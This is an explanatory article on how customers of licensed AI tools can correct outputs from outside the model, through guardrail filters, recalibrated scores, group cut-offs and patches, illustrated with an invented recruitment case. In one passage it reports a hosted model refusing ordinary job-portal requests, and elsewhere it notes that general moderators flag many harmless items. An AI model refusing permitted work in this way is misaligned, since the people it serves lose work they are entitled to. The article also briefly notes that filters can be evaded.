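# Overriding AI outputs without changing the model: technical and contractual conditions for customers

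## What does it mean to override an output without changing the model?

To override an AI output, such as a score, label or piece of text, is to change what people see or act on without changing the model, the trained program that produced it. A customer's staff can reject or rewrite the output, and its own software can block, adjust or replace it. Many organisations license AI tools from suppliers that keep control of the model, so they usually cannot fix the model themselves when it gives a wrong answer.

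The following example, used throughout, is invented. An employer licenses a recruitment tool that takes an applicant's CV and a job description and returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short written summary. Recruiters normally invite applicants who score 60 or more. Dana Reyes, who has applied for a payroll post, scores 41, and her summary includes the sentence "No payroll experience." Her CV lists six years of payroll experience under the heading "Wage administration".

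### The model and the system around it

A model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights using examples until the model can recognise patterns and perform tasks. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model uses them to calculate an output for each new input.

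Customers use a model as part of a larger deployed system. For the recruitment tool, that system also includes an upload page, a program that extracts the text of the CV, standing instructions about how to assess applicants, perhaps a filter for offensive language, and a store of past results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters.

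The border between an AI model and the system around it is not always clear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters plus the architecture, meaning the exact specification of the calculation that uses them. They count a doubtful item as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet this test, but the user's prompt, the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), documents that the system looks up, and the temperature (a setting for how random the choice of words is) do not. A filter that works from a word list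 also fails the test. A filter trained on examples does contain parameters, but it can work alone, so the sensible reading is that it is a second model.

Suppliers use the word more loosely. As Sun and colleagues point out, a commercial "model" is often a package of the bare model with safety filters and a system prompt. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes such a package: the model comes with safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and when the service declines a request, the customer's software receives a formally successful response with the marking "refusal" and the policy area concerned. The customer cannot look behind it. "Raw output" therefore means whatever the supplier's interface returns before the customer has done anything to it. (Legal definitions, which help to settle who owes which duties, draw lines of their own.)

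### A correction from outside

Write the model as f, the input as x and the raw output as f(x). For Reyes, x is the CV, the job description and the tool's standing instructions, and f(x) is the score of 41 with the summary. An outside correction is a second function, g, which takes the input and the raw output and returns what the employer will use:

g(x, f(x))

An override can be described as a function g applied to the model's output f(x). It can pass the output on, alter it, return nothing, or ignore it and supply something else. In every case f stays the same, because g does not change the model's parameters.

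*FactCorrector* (2026) describes a two-stage version of g for text. A critic model C takes the input x and the first answer y and produces feedback, which may be a number or a comment. A refining model R then uses all three to write a new answer, so that g(x, y) = R(x, y, C(x, y)). Both stages need only text. A recruiter does the same work by hand when she compares Reyes's summary with the CV, marks the false sentence and replaces it with "Six years of payroll work, listed as wage administration". She needs x, the CV, to do this; a manager who had only the summary could not spot the mistake.

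The score is harder to correct. The recruiter has good reason to reject 41, but she has no basis for choosing another number because she cannot calculate what f would have returned if it had handled the heading correctly. If she entered 75, later readers would mistake her judgement for a measurement. It would be better for her to mark the score as rejected and invite Reyes based on the CV. The employer's record then holds the raw output, the corrected version, her name and her reason.

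The next morning, a colleague submits the same CV for the same post, without the correction. The tool returns 41 and "No payroll experience." Another employer that licenses the same tool would get the same answer if it submitted the same file.

An unchanged model may not return the same text for the same input, because language models usually choose words by a random draw. The output f(x) is then one sample from the probability distribution of outputs Y given input x, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) writes as p(Y|x). OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, lists a "seed" setting meant to make repeated requests return the same result, but OpenAI never guaranteed that it would always work and has since deprecated it. Leaving f unchanged therefore means leaving the distribution unchanged. On a second run, Reyes's score might be identical and her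 summary worded slightly differently, but the new wording would be poor evidence that the supplier had changed anything.

### Why fine-tuning is something else

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the model's parameters and so replaces f with a different function, f′. So does parameter editing, in which an engineer directly alters selected weights to change a particular behaviour. In both cases f′(x) may differ from f(x) for any x, including applicants nobody had complained about. An outside correction changes only the outputs the customer applies it to, and removing it restores the old outputs.

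Some suppliers let customers fine-tune models, but OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start. Since 2 July, those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to train another. The remaining customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models.

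Small trained attachments to a frozen model fall between the two. Sun and colleagues count one common type, the low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, as part of the model, because it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use on its own. The module in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) is harder to classify. It takes the last internal state of a frozen language model, Gemma 4 E2B, and helps to produce corrected scores for the next word. The module has about 34 million trained parameters, roughly 0.73% of the 4.65 billion in the model's text part. Under the rule that parts which jointly produce one result count as one model, the combination is arguably a new model. Yet the frozen base still computes exactly what it did before, and detaching the module restores the old answers. In the notation, f is unchanged, and g works on an internal state of f rather than on f(x).

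### New instructions and supplied documents

Suppose the supplier lets the employer add the line "Treat wage administration as payroll experience" to the standing instructions, and Reyes's score rises from 41 to 70. The employer has changed the input, but the model is the same. If c is the added line, then f(x) = 41 and f(c, x) = 70, with the same function f. A glossary of job titles that the tool looks up and adds to each request also changes only the input.

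There is one complication, and it is a mathematical one. *Learning without training* (2025) analyses the blocks from which current language models are built and derives a formula for the effect of added context. In the simplest case, running a block with the context gives the same result as running it without the context on slightly different weights:

T(c, x; W) = T(x; W + ΔW)

Here T is the block, W its stored weights and ΔW a change of "rank 1", meaning that the whole change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers. So an instruction acts rather like a tiny, temporary fine-tune. But W itself does not change, and a request without c runs on W alone. A customer's instruction therefore affects only the customer's own requests that include it.

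### One applicant or every applicant

In the strict sense, an override is a person's decision about one particular output, such as the recruiter's decision about Reyes. In the notation, g changes f(x) in that one case and returns it unchanged in all others. A standing correction is a rule or program by which g changes the output whenever a condition holds, without a person deciding each case.

The employer might write a rule that deletes "No payroll experience" from any summary if the CV contains the words "wage administration". Unlike the recruiter's one-off decision, this would help the next applicant who uses Reyes's heading. It would also delete a true sentence about someone whose CV mentions "a placement with no wage administration duties". A recruiter can base an override on the facts of the case but has to make it again each time, whereas a rule takes little effort to repeat but gives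 wrong results wherever its condition is badly written. Many employers would probably want a program to flag suspicious summaries and a recruiter to decide what to do with them.

### Four places to intervene

A customer can act on the input, on the generation step, on the finished output or on the decision that follows.

The employer could change the input by replacing "Wage administration" with "Payroll" in the extracted text, or by adding the instruction above. Either change can improve the score and the summary at once. But the result still depends on f, which may give the new wording less weight than the employer hoped, so someone has to check the new output.

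A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these logits into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), and the system draws one token and appends it to the input for the next step. OpenAI lets customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before the draw. A bias of b multiplies a token's probability relative to any unbiased token by exp(b), which is about 2.7 for a bias of 1, while a bias of −100 effectively bans the token. The bias leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but each altered draw becomes part of the input and so affects all the text that follows.

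This control is too crude for Reyes's case, because banning the word "No" would not make her summary true. A more useful control requires the output to follow a fixed format, such as one with a field for years of payroll experience. This guarantees that the field exists, but not that the number in it is correct.

Customers also cannot count on having these controls. OpenAI warns that support for them differs between models. In July 2025 Microsoft listed temperature, log probabilities and logit bias among the settings that did not work with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a customer's software tries to force it to use a particular tool.

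Customers usually have the most freedom to make changes at the finished output. They can rewrite text, rescale a score, or place a commercial filter between the tool and its users. Finally, the recruiter can override the output at the decision stage by inviting Reyes to an interview without changing the score or summary. This requires no technical access, but the false sentence stays on file, and the manager who interviews her may read it.

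### What the customer can see

Which of these corrections are possible depends largely on the customer's access level, that is, on how much of the model's working the supplier exposes. Researchers usually speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and they do not agree on the middle term:

- *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for someone who holds the logs, prompts and document stores without the weights, typically an enterprise that deploys another company's model.
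- Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, have outside safety testers in mind and use it for partial access to the model's internals, such as hidden activations or log probabilities.
- *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) counts a customer who receives probabilities as black-box, and reserves "grey-box" for methods that need the raw logits.

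Plain names avoid the muddle.

| Access level | What the customer receives | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | Text, or a label such as "recommended" | Human review, rewriting, blocking, replacement, rules about words, a corrector model that works on text |
| Scores or probabilities | Also a number for the result, for each possible label or for likely next tokens | Also new cut-offs, rescaled scores, sending borderline cases to a person |
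| Internal states | Also the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output | Also a correction module trained on those numbers |
| Parameters | Also the weights themselves | Also fine-tuning and editing, which replace f |

Suppliers have reasons to stay near the top of this table. *Adapting in the Dark* explains that raw logits make a model easier to copy, and Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities can reveal details of its size and architecture. An honest customer with the complete set of probabilities can rescale its results just as well without the logits, because the logarithms of those probabilities equal the logits up to a constant, which softmax cancels. A customer with only a partial list can't rescale as well, and OpenAI returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for models that support this.

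The employer in the example falls under two rows of the table. It has a score for each applicant, so it can move the cut-off or rescale the scores, but it does not know whether a score of 41 represents a probability. For the summary, it has only the finished text. This does not determine whether it can add instructions, because a customer that can see a model's working cannot always configure the system around it, and vice versa. An enterprise that builds its own application on a supplier's model writes the prompts and keeps the logs. The buyer of a packaged recruitment tool may have only a results page and an export file, in which case the only input it can correct is the CV it uploads.

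## How do rules and filters around a model change what reaches the user?

A guardrail layer is software outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and then passes, flags, blocks or alters them. The part that checks outputs is one form of the function g, and it needs only the finished text. Several layers may act on the same request. The model's developer may run its own filters, and the supplier of the recruitment tool may have added more. The employer can add another set between the tool and its recruiters, but it controls only the filters it adds.

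### One request from start to finish

Suppose Dana Reyes's CV and summary both go through Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Guardrails first checks the input against every filter the customer has switched on, running the checks in parallel. If a filter blocks the input, the application receives a message the customer wrote in advance instead of a model answer. Otherwise the model generates an answer, and Guardrails checks that too. An answer that passes reaches the application unchanged. When Guardrails blocks an input, the customer pays only for that check, but when it blocks an answer, the customer pays for both checks and the model's whole answer.

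Microsoft offers a similar layer in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. For agents, which are AI systems that operate other software, it can also check what the agent proposes to send to a tool and what the tool sends back.

Products differ in what they do when a filter finds something. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions. "Block" replaces the text with a prepared message. "Mask" replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}, and works only with the filter for sensitive information. "Detect" leaves the text alone and reports what the filter found. Microsoft lets customers choose to annotate the text, or to annotate and block it.

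A customer that wants a new answer or a human decision generally has to build that step itself. *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024) describes a news outlet that scans AI-written drafts for copied text before its editors review them. The employer could similarly send flagged summaries to a recruiter.

The employer's software could also request a new summary from the tool and check it. This helps when the fault came from random word choice. It helps much less if the model misreads "Wage administration" every time, because each retry gives the filter another chance to miss the mistake. If a filter misses 10% of bad summaries, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five bad versions gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The employer would do better to allow one retry and then call in a recruiter.

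### Word lists and fixed patterns

The simplest filters match exact words. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that allows up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each. The employer could add "no payroll experience" to the list to block Reyes's false summary. But the filter doesn't check the CV, so it would also block that phrase for someone who has never done payroll. It would also miss "has not worked in payroll", which is equally false about Reyes.

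Customers can also describe a pattern rather than a word, such as the form of a bank account number. On a larger scale, the Microsoft check that Shao describes compares an answer with an index of song lyrics, news articles, recipes and other published text, and returns "true" if it finds a match. (Some suppliers make a filter of this kind a condition of their output indemnity, the promise to defend a customer against infringement claims.)

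Fixed rules always give the same result for the same text, and someone can trace a block to the entry that caused it, but the rules can't recognise meaning. A crude list is probably why ChatGPT for a time would not write certain people's names.

### Classifiers with a threshold

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as hate or violence. It can detect insults that are not on a blocklist. It returns a score or a level, and the filter acts when that value reaches a set threshold.

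The levels mean different things in different products. AWS grades confidence that the text is harmful, while Microsoft grades how severe the harm is. A mild insult in plain words might therefore rate high with AWS and low with Microsoft. The settings also run in opposite directions. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest filter strength because it blocks text that the classifier rates as harmful with low, medium or high confidence. In Microsoft's product, a threshold of "High" flags only the most severe content. An employer that chose "High" in both would get AWS's strictest filter and Microsoft's loosest. Microsoft's documentation also labels its "High" setting "most restrictive", which contradicts its own description of what the setting flags.

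Microsoft sets the default threshold for "hate and fairness" at medium severity. One of its examples of medium severity is a statement that old people should not be hired, especially to work with computers, so the default filter should stop a summary that said this. Microsoft rates stereotypes and prejudiced views as low severity, which the filter lets through, so a summary that described an older applicant as "probably slow to learn new software" might well reach the recruiter.

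The employer could lower the threshold to catch that sentence. But Microsoft's low level also covers positive statements about identity groups and statements defending them, so the stricter filter might block the CV of someone who had campaigned for disabled workers. If the classifier puts the sentence and the CV at the same level, no threshold will block one and allow the other.

### A second model with a written policy

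A customer can write a policy in ordinary language and have a second language model judge text against it, instead of relying on fixed categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model made for this purpose. Meta's Llama Guard models fall between this approach and an ordinary classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes them as language models fine-tuned to label a prompt or an answer "safe" or "unsafe" and to name the category of harm.

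AWS has a more limited feature that lets customers define topics to exclude. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* allows 30 topics, with definitions of up to 200 characters each, and tells customers not to write exceptions or use topics to catch names. A bank can exclude investment advice this way, but the employer could not write "statements that an applicant lacks experience, unless the CV confirms it".

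A general-purpose language model could take both that policy and the CV as input, which makes it the most promising of these filters for Reyes's case. But it might misread the CV just as the recruitment tool did. General models also raise many false alarms as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that they flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. All four specialised filters in the comparison had lower rates, although they could miss more when the harm fell outside the categories in their documentation.

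*Safety-Flag* includes examples of two opposite errors. The general model OLMo-2-7B did not flag the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur, while two other models did. In the second example, a moderator flagged a harmless statement that someone had made about themselves. In recruitment, the second kind of error could affect applicants who mention a disability or a religion in their CVs.

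### Checking an answer against its source

An ordinary content filter should pass "No payroll experience." because it is not hateful, violent or obscene. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that is more relevant here. The customer supplies a source, a question and the model's answer, and the layer scores separately whether the source supports the answer and whether the answer is relevant to the question. The customer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99, and the layer can block any answer that falls below either one. In AWS's example, the source lists London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" fails the first test because the source doesn't support it, and "The capital of UK is London" fails the second if the question was about Japan.

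With Reyes's CV as the source, the false sentence ought to get a low score for support. That depends on whether the check connects wage administration with payroll, which is exactly what the recruitment tool failed to do. True sentences may cause trouble as well. In the default version of the check, anything that the source does not state lowers the score, even a reasonable inference. Few applicants list the experience they don't have, so the check might also give a low score to a correct "No payroll experience." AWS has a second version that allows for reasoning, and suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for such uses. (If the application shows text while the model is still writing, the layer may mark an irrelevant answer only after the user has read it.)

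None of these text filters would help with the score of 41, which is only a number.

### What the customer sets and what the supplier fixes

| Product | The customer sets | The supplier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Which filters run, how strict they are, its own words and topics, the blocking message, and whether to block or only detect | The definitions of hate, violence and the other categories, the profanity list, and the models behind the filters |
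| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Severity thresholds, points at which to check, its own blocklists, and (for models) whether to annotate or block | The definitions of categories and severity levels, the classifiers, and who may switch the main content filters off |

The supplier's half of this table can change while the customer's settings stay the same. AWS updates its filter models automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. A summary that passed in March might therefore be blocked in June, even if neither the employer nor the recruitment supplier has changed anything.

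Microsoft lets only approved customers switch off its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a filter keeps blocking legitimate text, a customer can try another threshold but cannot retrain the classifier. Microsoft advises contacting its support service in such cases. It says it trained and tested these filters specifically on eight languages and that quality may vary in others, so an employer that receives CVs in Polish would need to run its own tests.

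Some refusals come from the model rather than the filter, and no filter setting will remove them. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained that Microsoft's service refused ordinary requests for a job portal even with some filters at their loosest setting. The complaint alone does not establish the reason. But when Microsoft's filter blocks something, the application receives an error or a marker that names the filter, so a polite refusal in ordinary prose is more likely to come from the model.

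The employer can use AWS's filters even if its recruitment tool runs on another company's model. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an application can send text to the filters without calling an AWS model. The employer only has to get the text out of the recruitment tool, by export or through a programming interface. It should also check its logs because, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, blocked content appears there as plain text if the customer has turned on model request logging.

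### Why most blocks can be false

A filter can classify nearly every output correctly and still be wrong about most of the outputs it stops. Suppose the tool produces 10,000 summaries, of which 100 are bad. If a filter catches 90% of the bad summaries and flags 2% of the good ones, it stops 90 bad summaries and 198 good ones.

- It stops 90 bad summaries and misses 10.
- It also stops 2% of 9,900, which is 198 good summaries.
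- It therefore stops 288 in all, and 198 of these, or about 69%, are false blocks.

The figure of 2% is the share of good outputs that the filter stops, whereas 69% is the share of its blocks that are mistakes. Vendors usually quote the first, and the people who deal with blocked cases experience the second. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, r the share of those that the filter catches, and m the share of good outputs that it flags, then

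share of blocks that are false = m(1 − b) / [rb + m(1 − b)]

The share of blocks that are false depends heavily on b, the proportion of summaries that are bad. If b were 10%, the same filter would stop 900 bad summaries and 180 good ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be false. A better model produces fewer bad summaries, so a larger share of the blocks can be false even though the filter has not changed.

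The filter's threshold determines how many bad summaries it misses and how many good ones it flags. If a stricter setting caught 95% of the bad summaries but flagged 6% of the good ones, the employer would stop five more bad summaries but wrongly block 396 more good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged summaries. If the filter sends them to a recruiter, the original setting produces 288 summaries to read, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each, compared with more than 330 hours for all 10,000. If blocked applicants instead drop off the recruiter's list, 198 applicants with good summaries lose their chance because of the filter, even at the original setting.

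### How well filters do in tests

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 filters on more than 100,000 test items in eight fields, including human resources. The researchers took rules from over 150 published policies and had language models write texts that broke each rule, along with safe texts on the same subject. The human resources items cover discriminatory hiring, privacy breaches and workplace misconduct. Two of the nine authors list Virtue AI, an AI security company, as an affiliation, but none of the 19 filters comes from the authors' listed institutions.

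In the part based on the policies of service and infrastructure companies, the smaller of two IBM filters, Granite Guardian 3B, caught 89.1% of the bad items. Amazon's filter caught 43.3%, Llama Guard 4 23.7% and Microsoft's 2.6%. Microsoft's main text categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, none of which covers a leaked personnel file, so its result probably measures how well the filter fits the employer's concerns. These results are from 2025, and suppliers may have changed their filters since.

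Granite Guardian had a high detection rate, but it also flagged good items. Kang and colleagues report an F1 score of 80.1, which combines the share of bad items caught with the share of flags that were right. Together, the score and the detection rate imply that up to about 27% of its flags were false. The test set was designed to have similar numbers of good and bad items, so the proportion of false flags would be far higher in a real stream of mostly good summaries.

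*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters and found that many erred heavily in one direction, either blocking much of the safe text or missing much of the unsafe text. PolyGuard-8B, which is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD test set, was one of the more balanced filters. It missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Its F1 score on the models' final answers was only 29.89, although that result may come from prompts written to get around the filter.

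*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared 15 filters and measured their speed. The maker of one filter ran the comparison, so the table below omits that filter and shows results on the test items the paper calls "clean". The last column applies the formula above to a stream in which 1% of the items are bad. It is approximate because most of the published rates are rounded to whole percentages.

| Filter | Source of the test | Bad items caught | Good items flagged | Median delay | Blocks that would be false |
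|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | *TRACE* | 90% | 9% | – | 91% |
| SingGuard-2B | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 88% | 1% | 53 ms | 53% |
| Nvidia Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 74% | 4% | 243 ms | 84% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 62% | 7% | 86 ms | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 57% | 2% | 63 ms | 78% |

SingGuard comes close to the hypothetical filter in the arithmetic, but the others fall well short. The two test sets differ, so their rows are not directly comparable. *Exstill* (2026), a comparison by another filter maker, used 72,229 items in six languages. On a set of harmless items, gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the items, while the maker's own filter flagged 9.8%. False-flag rates from 1% to 29% suggest that the choice of test items matters about as much as the choice of filter.

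So the employer needs figures for its own summaries. It could run a filter in AWS's detect mode, which blocks nothing, on 1,000 old summaries that recruiters have already compared with the CVs. If 1% are bad, the 990 good summaries are enough for a fair estimate of the false-flag rate, but the ten bad ones are too few to show whether the filter catches 90% or 60% of bad summaries. To measure that, the employer would have to collect more bad summaries or write some.

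All these rates also depend on nobody trying to defeat the filter. Kang and colleagues found that people can evade filters, and there are theoretical limits to what any filtering from outside the model can guarantee.

### How long the checks take

Filters for live conversations have to be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of checks and reports a 90th-percentile time of 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. The system achieves this partly by rejecting prompts over a length limit without checking them, which affected 2.1% of real traffic. In recruitment, a rule like that would block an applicant just for sending a long CV.

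How often the filter runs also affects the delay. If the model takes time T to write an answer and each check takes D, one check at the end gives a total of T + D. If the filter checks each of M sentences before releasing it, and the model waits during each check, the total is T + MD. *SentGuard* (2026) reports an average of 16 pieces per answer and 36 milliseconds per check, so a single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds and checking every piece adds 576. If the filter checks one sentence while the model writes the next, the added delay falls to about 36 milliseconds, provided that the model takes longer to write a sentence than the filter takes to check it.

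Filters that write out their reasoning are far slower than filters that return only a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports about 10 seconds per verdict for a reasoning filter and 68 milliseconds for a label-only one. The fast filter was also more accurate at judging answers, though its makers did the measuring. Ten seconds would be too long to wait in a chat window, but the employer's recruiters open their summaries hours after the tool writes them, so the employer could use a slow filter if that filter caught more of the tool's mistakes.

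## How can scores and classifications be corrected after the model has produced them?

An applicant's score matters only through the decision that the employer attaches to it. The employer can therefore leave the score alone and change the rule that turns it into an invitation, or it can replace the score with a number that means more. Both are standing corrections, and neither requires access to the model. (Overrides of single scores have problems of their own.)

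### Moving the cut-off

The employer's usual cut-off is 60. Lowering it brings in more qualified and unqualified applicants, and raising it excludes more of both. Lowering it to 40 would be a poor way to correct the one misread heading behind Dana Reyes's score of 41, because everyone else who scored between 40 and 59 would get an interview too.

A better reason to move the cut-off is that one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose p is the probability that an applicant is qualified, a wasted interview costs w, and missing a qualified applicant costs m. Inviting the applicant then has an expected cost of (1 − p)w and rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of pm, so inviting is cheaper when

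p > w / (w + m)

If missing a good applicant is four times as bad as wasting an interview, the employer should invite anyone who has more than a 20% chance of being qualified. This threshold applies to probabilities, however, and the supplier has provided nothing to suggest that a score of 41 means a 41% chance.

### Turning scores into frequencies

Recalibration replaces each score with the share of past applicants with that score who turned out to be qualified. If 90 of the 200 past applicants who scored 60 to 69 were qualified, a score in that range becomes 45%, give or take about seven percentage points.

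The employer can fit a curve instead of using separate bands. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))), where s is the score and past results determine a and b. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never falls as the score rises. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a single number, so it suits customers who receive logits or a full set of probabilities.

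Recalibration helps when the decision uses the score as a probability, as in the cost formula above. It does not make the tool better at telling applicants apart. A Platt curve that rises with the score keeps applicants in the same order, so an employer that always interviews the 50 highest scorers would interview the same 50 people.

The employer also has almost no evidence about what a score of 41 means, because it learns whether applicants are qualified mainly by interviewing them, and it interviews people who score 60 or more. To get that evidence, it would have to interview a random sample of low scorers, and it would probably also find a few people in Reyes's position.

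A mapping that is right for one pool of applicants can be wrong for the next. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives a correction for cases where the share of qualified people changes but the distribution of scores among the qualified, and among the unqualified, does not. For example, 20% of applicants might have been qualified when the employer recalibrated, but only 10% of those who answer a new advertisement. The odds of being qualified have then fallen from 0.2/0.8 to 0.1/0.9, so the employer multiplies every applicant's odds by 0.44. For an applicant rated at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.44, which is a probability of about 31%. The paper applies this adjustment separately to each demographic group and recommends recalibrating first.

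Recalibration can improve or worsen how a tool treats different groups. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied 168,550 student records from an Ontario college that uses purchased software to predict which students will fail to finish. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a substitute of the same general type. Without changing this substitute, they recalibrated its outputs separately for domestic and international students. Among students who succeeded, the gap between women and men in the share correctly predicted to succeed fell from 5.5 percentage points to 3.5.

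For students who did not succeed, however, recalibration made wrong predictions of success more common, especially for international students. The original model made this error for 41.3% of the international students and 37.4% of the domestic ones. After recalibration, the figures were 56.3% and 43.8%, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 12.5 percentage points. McConvey and colleagues say it widened "slightly", which seems inconsistent with their own table. Recalibration had raised some students' scores above a cut-off of about 50%, so those students would no longer appear on an adviser's list. An employer that recalibrates its scores should therefore choose its cut-off again.

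### Separate cut-offs for separate groups

A single cut-off can miss more qualified people in one group than in another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed giving each group its own. Their "equal opportunity" criterion requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection in every group:

Pr(invited | qualified, group A) = Pr(invited | qualified, group B)

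A stricter criterion, "equalized odds", requires unqualified people to have equal chances as well.

Suppose the employer has raised its cut-off to 70 for a popular post. Groups A and B each have 300 applicants, 100 of them qualified. Both the tool and these numbers are invented.

| Cut-off | Qualified invited, A | Qualified invited, B | Unqualified invited, A | Unqualified invited, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
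| 70 for everyone | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| 70 for A, 62 for B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| 62 for everyone | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

With a cutoff score of 70 for everyone, 80% of the people invited from each group are qualified, so recruiters who met them would notice nothing wrong. But the recruiters never meet the qualified applicants who weren't invited, 20 from group A and 40 from group B.

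Lowering group B's cut-off to 62 gives 20 more qualified applicants an interview and satisfies equal opportunity. It also adds 25 interviews with unqualified applicants, and the share of group B's interviewees who are qualified falls from 80% to 67%. An applicant from group B who scores 65 now gets an interview, while an applicant from group A with the same score does not. Some people would call that unfair to the applicant from group A. Others would say that, in this example, a cut-off of 70 was harder for qualified people in group B to meet.

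Equalized odds would still fail, because the employer invites 10% of unqualified applicants from group A and 20% from group B. If the scores are sufficiently fine-grained, one fixed cut-off per group is always enough for equal opportunity, but Hardt and colleagues show that equalized odds may require a lottery. The employer would set two cut-offs within a group, invite everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and draw lots for those in between. To match group B's new rates here, it would have to invite 20 more unqualified applicants from group A without inviting any additional qualified ones. Few employers would do this, and it is hard to see whom it would help.

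The employer needs past outcomes for both groups to set these cut-offs, and must know each new applicant's group to apply them. Many employers will lack one or the other.

### When two applicants have the same score

If Martin Cole, who has never worked in payroll, applies for the same payroll post as Reyes and also scores 41, any cut-off will accept both or reject both. Recalibration will give both the same percentage, and a lottery will give both the same chance. In general, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ have the same score s, any correction g that uses only the score must return g(s) for both. It therefore cannot take account of the six years of payroll work on Reyes's CV.

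Group cut-offs relax this limit very little. Hardt and colleagues define a "derived" prediction as one that uses only the score and the person's group, perhaps with some randomness. If Reyes and Cole belonged to different groups, such a correction could separate them, but by group, not by experience.

The loss is greater when the tool returns a label. A tool that marked people only as "recommended" or "not recommended" would group Reyes with every other rejected applicant, from those who just missed the cutoff to those with no relevant experience.

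Scores also do not show why groups differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the best score directly used group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it used only a feature, such as income, that actually predicted the outcome but was unevenly distributed between the groups. Many people would object to the first model and accept the second, but a customer cannot tell which one it has bought by testing only scores, groups and outcomes.

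### Patches that use the input

A correction that uses the CV can avoid this limit. The rule in the first section that deleted "No payroll experience" from certain summaries used the CV in this way, but nobody had checked whether it did more good than harm.

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, provide a way to check. A bias bounty invites outsiders to find groups of people for whom a model works badly. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping algorithm, with written submissions and human judges. Globus-Harris and colleagues ask for something more exact: each participant submits a rule that picks out a subgroup, together with a replacement rule, h, that makes better predictions for it. A complaint alone is not enough, because some cases may be hard for any model. If f is the original model, the patched output is

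F(x) = h(x) if x is in the subgroup, and f(x) otherwise

An automatic check accepts the patch only if it reduces error enough on held-out data, meaning cases with known outcomes that were not used to write the rule. The reduction in the total error rate equals the subgroup's share of all cases multiplied by the reduction in the subgroup's error rate. A patch that cuts the error rate from 30% to 20% for 10% of applicants and changes nothing for the other 90% therefore lowers the total error rate by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

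The software tries accepted patches from newest to oldest, uses the first that applies, and falls back on f if none does. If total error starts at 15%, for example, and every patch must remove at least one percentage point, there can be at most 15 patches. A new patch may overlap with an old one and undo part of its benefit, so Globus-Harris and colleagues add a mechanism that preserves earlier gains, apart from small estimation errors.

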